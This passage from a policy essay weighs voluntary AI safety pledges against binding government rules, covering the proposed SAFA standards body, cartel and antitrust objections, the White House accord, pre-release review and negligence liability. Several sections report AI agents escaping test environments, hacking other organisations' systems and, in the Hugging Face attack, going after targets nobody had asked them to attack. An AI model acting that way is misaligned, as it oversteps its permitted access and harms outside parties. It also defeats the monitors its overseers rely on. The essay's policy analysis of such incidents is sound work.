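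A month's delay matters when leading laboratories release models within weeks of one another, and a company that waited alone could fall behind several competitors. If all of them had to wait, though, their order would barely change. The objection to delay is stronger where foreign competitors are concerned. Hassabis would hold foreign models to the same test in the American market, but their developers could release them elsewhere without waiting, and Thomas accepts that blocking will not stop a determined American from using them.

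Meta suggests giving the government partly trained models, along with technical staff. This could reveal some dangers earlier and shorten any later review, but it could not replace that review, because a partly trained model may lack the abilities of the finished one. Meta also has an interest in these proposals. 李 reports that Meta was not expected to be among the first companies SAFA assessed, but could come under SAFA's standards if its models became capable enough.

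### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with SAFA's founders. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them, an arrangement he calls "a cartel by any other name". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also described the companies' policy as cartel-like, according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

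Gomez's best example is the credit-rating business. In 1975, the SEC needed bond ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. It gave official status to three rating firms and never published criteria by which others could earn it. Twenty-five years later, there were still only three. The companies whose bonds they rated paid them, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

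SAFA's plan to decide who may audit AI companies is uncomfortably similar to this. The example should also worry people who think government supervision is enough, because the SEC created the barrier. SAFA could solve part of the problem by publishing its criteria and accepting any auditor who met them. Payment is a harder problem, and Thomas proposes charging companies that sell computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single AI developer could threaten to withdraw its money.

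Gomez's other example is a European exemption from competition law that carmakers lobbied for in 1985. They argued that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them. This is a weaker parallel because the exemption concerned each carmaker's control over its own dealers and repairers, while the AI proposals involve an agreement between rivals.

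Hassabis's partial answer to the cartel charge is that any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model, and smaller developers would have no new duties until they did. A conventional cartel would be unlikely to exempt the small competitors it wanted to keep out. Thomas adds that the cost of taking part would be trivial compared with that of the computing power needed to train a frontier model.

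However, the exemption ends just when a newcomer becomes a serious competitor, and whoever sets the threshold and the tests can then obstruct it. Hassabis would have the standards body set both. Thomas would have the supervising agency control the threshold, because established companies would want to set it to suit themselves, and would have independent governors outnumber industry ones on the board. Both protections are sensible, but SAFA has no supervising agency to control the threshold, and nobody has said whether its board will be composed this way.

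Other critics expect the rules to be too soft. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that people who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. Both complaints could be true of the same rule. If SAFA required a procedure that its founders already followed but a newcomer would have to build from scratch, the rule would burden the newcomer without making the founders any safer. AI executives made a related offer to G7 leaders, and Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting it on condition that governments and civil society join the process and that the results are enforceable.

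### Competition law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise to compete less can be illegal even if the motive is safety. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that AI companies want to work together to prevent a catastrophe but fear being held liable for doing so, and that policymakers already have the tools to fix this. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination. He suggests that until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. The Banks–Schiff bill of July 2026 would also ease the problem.

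How broad an exemption the companies need depends on what they want to do together. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen need not affect prices or release dates, but an agreement to hold back models plainly would. The standards body Hassabis has proposed could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary, and Altman said in September that he wanted the industry to coordinate to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely".

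A slowdown may be the most valuable thing such a body could arrange if frontier models became very dangerous. But a cartel would also slow releases to protect its members from competition, and outsiders could not easily tell from the companies' announcements which was happening. An antitrust exemption for shared tests and incident reports would therefore be much easier to justify than one that let SAFA's founders agree on when to release their models. A government agency should have to approve each release agreement and set a date for it to end.

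## The case for voluntary pledges without new law

On 29 September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly drafted. Five days earlier, The Information had reported that the three companies hoped to launch SAFA. The accord is simpler than SAFA and sets up no regulator or standards body. Each company promises to control its own models, check that the controls work, and hire an outsider to check them again. The case for the accord is that companies can start this work at once, while a law would come later and cost more.

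The accord followed a separate arrangement made in the summer, under which companies may let the government test new models before release. Both are voluntary. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will "stick to a self-regulatory framework" for its major AI developers.

### The four layers

The accord is one page long, with a second page for signatures. The "super intelligence" in its title is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The accord then commits each company to four layers of controls and audits.

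The first layer is internal controls. During training and deployment, a company must monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend. Areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino links this wording to a series of incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents.

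In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator then separately assesses the same things. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

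Suppose a company's first layer includes software that raises an alarm when an AI agent tries to leave its test network. The internal team might stage an escape to test the alarm, and the external auditor might repeat the test or review the records. If the alarm failed twice in ten attempts, the board committee would hear about it and could ask when the engineers would fix it.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law one day, and said they would carry them out whether or not they were required to.

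### Who wrote it and who signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch at which the executives agreed on the text. Neither company signed, although both had joined the 2023 commitments.

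Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported where the idea came from. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, gives a fuller account. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump and circulated a draft, and Huang helped to gather support. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. All the sources are anonymous, but the accounts from the two news organisations are much the same.

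Zuckerberg had already spoken to Trump in August about the proposed regulator modelled on FINRA. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Trump made the call, and Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that the people appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach. Other reports say he advised against the idea altogether. In either case, one of the plan's best-known critics wrote the document that the White House adopted a month later. The drafting history is consistent both with his wanting to head off a regulator and with his thinking this was a better way to make models safer.

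The signatories and the White House disagreed on how much the accord had settled. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was something "the whole industry could come to". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the work finished. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, but he also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

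### The December dates

The September text contained no deadlines. The White House's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the companies to agree on some dates. The White House listed SpaceX among the companies in place of xAI; Musk runs both. The dates below come from Stan (2026), *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

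| Promise in the accord | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | A meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027, which the companies "will aim" to hold |
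| Regular meetings on standards | None |

These dates improve the accord because outsiders can now catch any of the six companies that has not hired an auditor by the end of the year. But a company could hire one on 31 December, receive the first report two years later, and still meet the deadline.

The order of the dates is also awkward. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the minimum standards are due, when an auditor hired at the end of December will have had at most a month to work. The first reviews will therefore probably depend on what the company's own staff tell the directors.

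It is also unclear whether all six companies will share the same "minimum internal standards", though the word "internal" suggests that each will write its own.

### Government review before release

The other half of the voluntary approach began with an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. On his first day back in office in January 2025, he had revoked President Biden's AI order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the June order as "a full circle". The June order does return to the same subject, but the new review is voluntary.

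Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before releasing it. The order is mainly about cybersecurity and national security. The National Security Agency writes classified tests of how well models can hack, and the Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity. Even these measures were contentious within the administration. The White House called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May after Sacks reportedly warned the president about what voluntary review might lead to.

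Officials worked out the details with companies over the summer and had a framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by early August. The companies reportedly negotiated protection for their intellectual property and a say in setting the threshold for covered models. A small developer with an ordinary chatbot has no reason to take part. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer should have submitted a model near the threshold, because the hacking tests are secret.

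A company that declines the review can still release its model. A company that takes part and dislikes the results can presumably do the same, since a voluntary review gives the government no veto. But refusing might still be risky. The Commerce Department's export controls had forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 without any law on pre-release testing, and a company may cooperate to avoid similar treatment. This makes the review somewhat less voluntary than it looks, and less predictable than a published rule.

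### Speed, flexibility and a common floor

The first argument for voluntary pledges is speed. The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, and the companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, while an ISO standard can take three years. The comparison is slightly unfair to ISO, because the executives agreed quickly by leaving out the slowest part of ISO's work, deciding what counts as good enough. Still, a company can form a team, hire an auditor and give a board committee its duties before that is decided, and it would probably need all three under a later law.

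A pledge is also easy to change. The accord puts cybersecurity first, though Anthropic had left criminal hacking off its own list of catastrophic risks in 2025. Its clause about models that break into other people's systems was a response to events of the previous few months. If the dangers change again, the companies could rewrite the accord at their next meeting.

The benefit of acting together may matter more. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts thought no AI company could credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Smaller precautions, such as spending two weeks on a strange test result, carry the same risk, and a promise that all the companies make at the same time reduces it. It also helps that the six include Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the FINRA-style regulator, since a stricter text might have had fewer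 signatures.

However, the companies described in that report wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules, not just simultaneous promises. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board, so a company considering a delay to a release still cannot see whether its rivals are being equally careful. The accord also does not cover Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed it.

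At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Companies have a commercial reason to want that confidence, particularly after a summer of reports about AI agents hacking strangers.

The political argument for voluntary pledges is that the alternative in 2026 was probably a different pledge or nothing. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, every binding review that Washington had proposed had "come back voluntary". Paul Christiano defended company policies on similar grounds in 2023.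 The lack of a stronger alternative gives companies a reason to sign the accord under this administration, but it does not give Congress a reason to be satisfied with the accord, because Congress can create a stronger alternative.

### Meta on the cost of delay

A month's review could end the United States' lead, as Meta fears, but only if that lead is small. If an American company finishes new models on 1 March, 1 June and 1 September and waits 30 days each time, every release comes a month late. The delays do not add up to three months, because the engineers work on the next model while the government tests the last one. If the company's nearest foreign rival is six months behind, the company keeps a five-month lead, but a rival only three weeks behind would get to market first.

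Meta's argument therefore holds if the race is close, but it is much weaker if the lead is comfortable. The company also loses a month of sales and of learning from customers each time, which matters even if no foreign competitor is near. But the June order sets 30 days as the maximum, and reviewers could avoid much of the delay by starting before the developer has finished its own tests.

Meta also belongs to the August framework, under which the government may test models for up to 30 days. This need not be hypocritical, since a company can reasonably accept a review that it may skip when a rival is about to release, yet object to a mandatory one. But companies are most tempted to cut testing short in a tight race, and if they skipped the review then, it would miss the releases that most need it.

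### Huang on the risks

Huang, by contrast, doubts many of the claims about AI's dangers. In June 2025, he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that Amodei seemed to think it so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang thought that the way to develop AI safely was to do it in the open.

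If Huang is right that catastrophe is remote, a month's delay has large drawbacks and prevents very little harm, while a light pledge offers some protection with little burden. At the White House in September, he said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict" and that "safety is how trust is earned". On this view, safety is part of a product's quality, and companies will supply it because customers want it. That is plausible for an agent that deletes its user's files, but much less so for a pathogen, since most of the victims would not be customers.

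Nvidia sells chips to the companies that train frontier models, so it would lose business if they slowed down. Huang could still be right. But by the time he signed the accord, three of the other five signatories had reported models that reached beyond their test environments. Those incidents are direct evidence that companies can lose control of a model during a test, though they do not show that a catastrophe is likely.

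### What "as intended" leaves open

The most serious problem with the accord is its wording. The internal team and the external auditor both check whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what each control is intended to do. For most dangers, the accord does not specify how well a control has to work or what result should stop a release.

Suppose that Northgate signs the accord. Its internal team confirms that staff asked all fifty biology questions and that the vice-president read the results, and the external auditor checks the records and agrees. The board committee receives two clean reports. The team, the auditor and the committee have all done their jobs, yet Northgate releases a model that can help a novice make a pathogen.

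The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence that the technology itself is operating as intended. The audits cannot justify that much confidence. An auditor can establish that a system works as its developer designed it, but the design may be inadequate. For example, a smoke alarm designed to go off only when the whole house is on fire could pass an audit and still warn the family upstairs too late.

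The accord does better with the other Northgate, which promised a laboratory trial with volunteers and cancelled it when a competitor announced a release date. An internal team should notice the missing trial, and an external auditor who asks for the results will find there are none. Anthropic's 2025 outline didn't require outside review, but it provided for penalties if Northgate lied, whereas the accord leaves the matter to Northgate's directors. The two approaches would work better together, because an auditor's report that contradicted a company's public certificate would be very useful to a state investigating the company, if the state could obtain it.

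Defenders of the accord can fairly reply that it leaves out particular tests for the same reason Anthropic's proposed disclosure law did. It makes sense to set up the teams, auditors and committees now and let the companies fill in the standards at their regular meetings. But those meetings have no dates, and a company that wants a strict standard cannot make the others accept it. Anthropic wants binding regulation, and Meta objects to review before release. If they have to agree on a standard, it will probably be close to what the less willing company already does.

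Defenders have a better answer in the clause on hacking, which describes a result. If one of Northgate's agents breaks into a hospital's network during a test, the control has failed, whatever Northgate intended when designing it. The word "unintended" leaves some room for argument, but little in a case like that. The text could have treated biological and chemical weapons the same way, for example by requiring that a model not give a novice substantial help in making one, but it lists them only as areas to monitor.

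Another reply is that the accord makes it harder for directors to ignore problems. A committee that has read about a failed control cannot later claim that nobody told it, and its members may worry about how the report would look in a lawsuit. That could be a strong incentive to act when an auditor finds a failure. But if a safety test consists of fifty easy questions and staff ask them every time, the auditor has no failure to report, so directors don't face that pressure.

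The companies can repair much of this by 31 January, when their minimum standards are due. If they adopt one written minimum that states what each control has to achieve, a clean audit at Meta will mean roughly the same as one at Anthropic. Northgate's fifty questions could still pass if each company writes its own minimum.

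## The case for binding government rules now

Under the September accord, six AI companies have until 31 January 2027 to produce minimum internal standards, and each may end up writing its own. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

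People who want binding rules now generally agree that safety standards are immature, but they don't think this means companies should make the decisions. Someone has to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release, even if the tests are poor, and at present that person usually works for the company that wants to sell it. A public official would have to rely on the same tests, but would not lose sales by blocking a release.

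### Why companies set low minimums

Companies that write their own rules tend to set the minimum near what they already do, as Anthropic did in its 2025 disclosure scheme. Such a minimum can still bring laggards up to the level of other companies, but it is high enough only if the leading companies are already careful enough.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, argued for binding government rules soon after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) proposes a rival scheme that, like Anthropic's, sorts models into four safety levels. Under the institute's scheme, a developer that doesn't meet the requirements for its level must stop until it does, and national or international bodies enforce this. The institute read Anthropic's policy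 as allowing development to continue as long as the company considered it safe.

Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management, criticised the same policies that October in a post called *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He argued that they lacked basic parts of risk management. Dam designers, for example, first decide what chance of failure is tolerable and then strengthen the design until the estimated chance is below that level. In a scaling policy, a company typically promises certain safeguards once a model has a certain ability, but doesn't state the chance of catastrophe that would remain. The company can keep that promise and still run a risk that the public would not accept.

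It is fair to reply that nobody in 2023 could have estimated that chance reliably, so any number would have been false precision. But a company that releases a model accepts the remaining risk whether or not it has estimated it. Campos's criticism is a good reason for someone other than the company to decide how much risk is tolerable.

Competition makes it costly for a company to exceed the minimum. Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical developer, runs a six-week trial to test whether its model helps novices with laboratory work, while a competitor asks its own model fifty questions and releases it two days later. Northgate loses six weeks of sales. If the law required both companies to run the trial, neither would lose ground to the other by doing so. Amodei now makes a similar argument. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes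 him as writing that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because a single defector could endanger the public even if every other company behaved well.

Anthropic has itself shown how voluntary cooperation can lapse. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had worked with it on earlier evaluations. The company may have had good reasons, but under a voluntary arrangement the institute could not insist on testing the model, however strong its case for doing so.

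An ISO standard can take three years to develop, and supporters of binding rules also worry that severe harm will come sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

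Amodei's forecast is one person's guess, but the argument doesn't depend on a forecast that dramatic. If the chance of a catastrophe were 3% a year, the chance of at least one during a three-year wait would be almost 9%. Nobody knows the real figure, which could be far lower. Still, waiting longer for standards increases the expected harm, and a company bears only part of that harm.

### Who has to prove what

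Drug companies have to show regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. The Future of Life Institute wanted the same rule for AI, with developers proving to government-appointed experts that they met the safety requirements.

Who bears the burden of proof matters because tests can be inconclusive. After an inconclusive test, the model goes on sale if the government must prove it dangerous, but stays off the market if the developer must prove it safe. Poor tests are inconclusive more often, so the choice matters most while standards are immature. Supporters of binding rules can therefore accept nearly everything the companies say about the state of testing and still draw the opposite conclusion.

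Northgate's fifty biology questions were inconclusive, but a disclosure law would let it release the model anyway. A panel of experts with the power to withhold approval would require Northgate to run a better test, and they would not need an agreed international standard to recognize that the first was inconclusive.

Regulators in other fields routinely license products under uncertainty. A drug trial may cover a few thousand patients when millions will take the medicine, so rare side effects can appear years after approval. The regulator still approves the drug if the evidence is good enough, and can withdraw the approval later.

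The comparison with medicine is limited because doctors can observe the result of a drug trial, such as whether patients recover, whereas an AI developer would have to show that something rare will not happen. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Software can easily make that many attempts, but the calculation holds only if they resemble the ones the safeguard will face in use, and a criminal will look for an unusual request that works.

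A strict burden of proof could therefore amount to a ban. The institute accepted this for some systems, and wanted an immediate pause on any that did not meet its standards while governments enacted those standards. It also proposed an interim rule that, until an international AI agency existed, models at its highest safety level would need approval from the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

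Even a workable burden of proof can cause long delays. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei complains that drug candidates typically take seven or eight years to get through American and European regulation, partly because regulators assume that most will not work. He wants AI regulation to resemble aviation regulation instead, with technical tests, audits and the power to block or reverse a release. But aviation regulators also make the manufacturer show that an aircraft is safe. A sensible rule for AI would require the developer to show that it had closed off specific, plausible routes to catastrophe, since no company could prove that no catastrophe would ever happen.

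### What Anthropic now proposes

Anthropic's June 2026 Advanced AI Framework keeps the duties from its 2025 disclosure scheme but adds outside evaluation and ways for a government agency to block or deter dangerous releases.

| | July 2025 proposal | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; models acting against their developers' intentions | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make these worse |
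| Outside check | None | At least one independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment |
| Regular reports | System card with each new model | System cards, plus a report on overall risk at least every six months |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report to the agency within 15 days |
| Strongest remedy | Civil penalty | Ban on further releases; in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |

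Under the 2026 scheme, the developer would first test its own models and publish a risk assessment. An independent evaluator would then receive the unredacted version, get access to the developer's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about how large the risks were.

The agency would review all this for violations. It could act if the company had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the result, or had too little time or access to do the job properly. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on. Anthropic presents this procedure as one of several possibilities and says policymakers could begin with something lighter.

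This would be much harder for Northgate to satisfy than the disclosure law. Its evaluator could say publicly that the fifty questions did not support the company's conclusion, and could study the model independently. If the evaluator then found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could seek to stop further releases. Tern, Northgate's smaller competitor, would still be exempt.

In his September essay, Amodei went further, calling for evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, for coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually for agreements with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would also limit how fast AI systems may be used to improve their successors. Stanton reports that the government would be able to block a model's training and internal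 use as well as its release.

That extension closes an important gap, because a check before release would have come too late to stop the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Why the company changed its mind

Amodei still defends disclosure as right for its time, but by June 2026 the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview had convinced him that disclosure was no longer enough. His September essay gives two more reasons for stricter rules. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He expected a more capable swarm with the same faults to do catastrophic damage, and he warned against treating the attack as one company's failure, since milder incidents had happened at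 other developers, including Anthropic.

These are reasonable grounds for changing a policy, but Anthropic also has commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A rule that slows everyone down equally tends to preserve the leader's position. Karpf would stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, which is an argument for setting the pace through public regulation rather than an agreement among companies. An agency that could block releases could also block Anthropic's, and Anthropic's models would be among the first it examined.

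A draft bill that leaked to Politico in October gives better grounds for suspicion. Anthropic had been showing it privately to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

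The word "imminent" could make a large difference. Suppose an evaluator finds that Northgate's model would give a novice real help in making a pathogen, but that the novice would need a year to finish the work. The risk is foreseeable, and the deaths could easily exceed 50. Northgate's lawyers would argue that the risk was not imminent, and they might win.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was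 Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and finds it inadequate, since a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. Anthropic soon said it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The June framework refers to a "significant" risk and the November essay to an "unacceptable" one. Either threshold would let the government act much earlier than an "imminent" one. Until Anthropic publishes a revised bill, it is hard to know which threshold the company will defend when Congress negotiates the bill.

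Other developers have supported parts of the same idea. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a new regulator should license the most capable models and the data centres that train them. OpenAI wants to build up CAISI as the government's central testing body, but has not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. A body that could test models but not halt their release would usefully give the public better information, but the developer would still decide whether to release a model.

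### Liability while the rules are missing

Courts can hold a company responsible for harm without waiting for a regulator. Under negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care must pay for the damage that results. Judges and juries apply this test to surgeons, shipowners and ladder makers, often when no technical standard covers the case.

Courts can judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that properly isolating a test network would have cost $2 million, and that leaving it as it was created a 5% chance of an attack causing $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so a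 careful company would have paid for the isolation. Probabilities are rarely this clear in real cases, but a court only has to decide whether the precaution was obviously worth taking.

A company can't escape liability simply by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By contrast, an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own procedures could have passed both tugs.

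California's suit against OpenAI may show how much of this reasoning carries over to frontier AI. The state filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Besides the claims about misleading safety statements, the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which roughly means interfering unreasonably with the safety or rights of the community. Public nuisance is a different claim from negligence, but much of the evidence about the company's conduct would be the same.

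*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate monitoring and safeguards. The state says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

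A court could examine most of these allegations without knowing how to measure the overall danger of a frontier model. It could use emails, budgets and witnesses to establish whether OpenAI's staff knew that the models could hack, whether anyone had reported holes in the test environment, what it would have cost to close them, and who was watching when the agents got out. OpenAI might reply that its methods were normal for the industry. Johnson notes that METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. The tugboat owners also defended themselves by pointing to industry practice.

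Florida sued OpenAI before California did, over the marketing of ChatGPT to the public, including children, as the Florida Attorney General's Office describes in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. California's case is more relevant to interim rules because it concerns how a developer handled experimental models in its own tests, which few other rules cover.

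Liability has serious gaps as an interim measure. It usually applies after the harm is done, and a company worth $500 billion can't pay for $2 trillion of damage, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped a terrorist, or whether the terrorist needed the help. An injunction, which California is seeking, can force a company to change its conduct before the next accident, but the state didn't have a strong case until after an attack.

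Amodei's November essay treats liability and regulation as complements. He writes that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. Keeping liability alongside regulation is particularly sensible during the interim, because if compliance were a complete defence, a weak early rule would leave the public worse protected than no rule.

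### Whether an agency would be arbitrary

The most obvious objection to a blocking power is that officials without a valid test would have to guess. They might stop a harmless model and let a dangerous one through. They might also favour companies on good terms with the president.

The Commerce Department cited undefined national security concerns when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as a de facto licensing scheme. So the government was already blocking models without a published test or a settled procedure. A statute could make that power less arbitrary, though it would also make the power permanent.

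Anthropic's framework contains several protections against favouritism. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a penalty, except in an emergency. It might be limited to acting on listed violations rather than its own view of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited court review. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) also has the government go to court to halt development, internal use or release.

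These protections deal fairly well with officials who want to punish a company for political reasons, but they do much less about honest mistakes. If the agency can act only on an evaluator's finding, the evaluator has to make the difficult judgement instead, with the same unreliable tests. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says that companies need to keep investing in "scientifically valid" ways to test their models, and that regulation will have less power without them.

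Limiting the agency's discretion also makes the choice of evaluator more important. Northgate would look for the firm least likely to find a problem, and a lenient report could leave the agency with no grounds to act. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. The leaked draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rules out explicit bribes, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to report favorably. Random assignment ought to be compulsory if evaluators' findings determine what the agency can do.

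### Staff and outdated rules

Governments also lack people who can test frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that, under a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have force only when CAISI finished its tests on time.

Suppose the agency can test six models a year and companies finish twelve. If a missed deadline means approval, six models a year are released untested, and companies have a reason to submit several at once. If a missed deadline means the release is delayed, the backlog grows by six models a year, and companies that have done nothing wrong are held up because the government hasn't hired enough staff. The second rule is safer but would be hard to defend for long.

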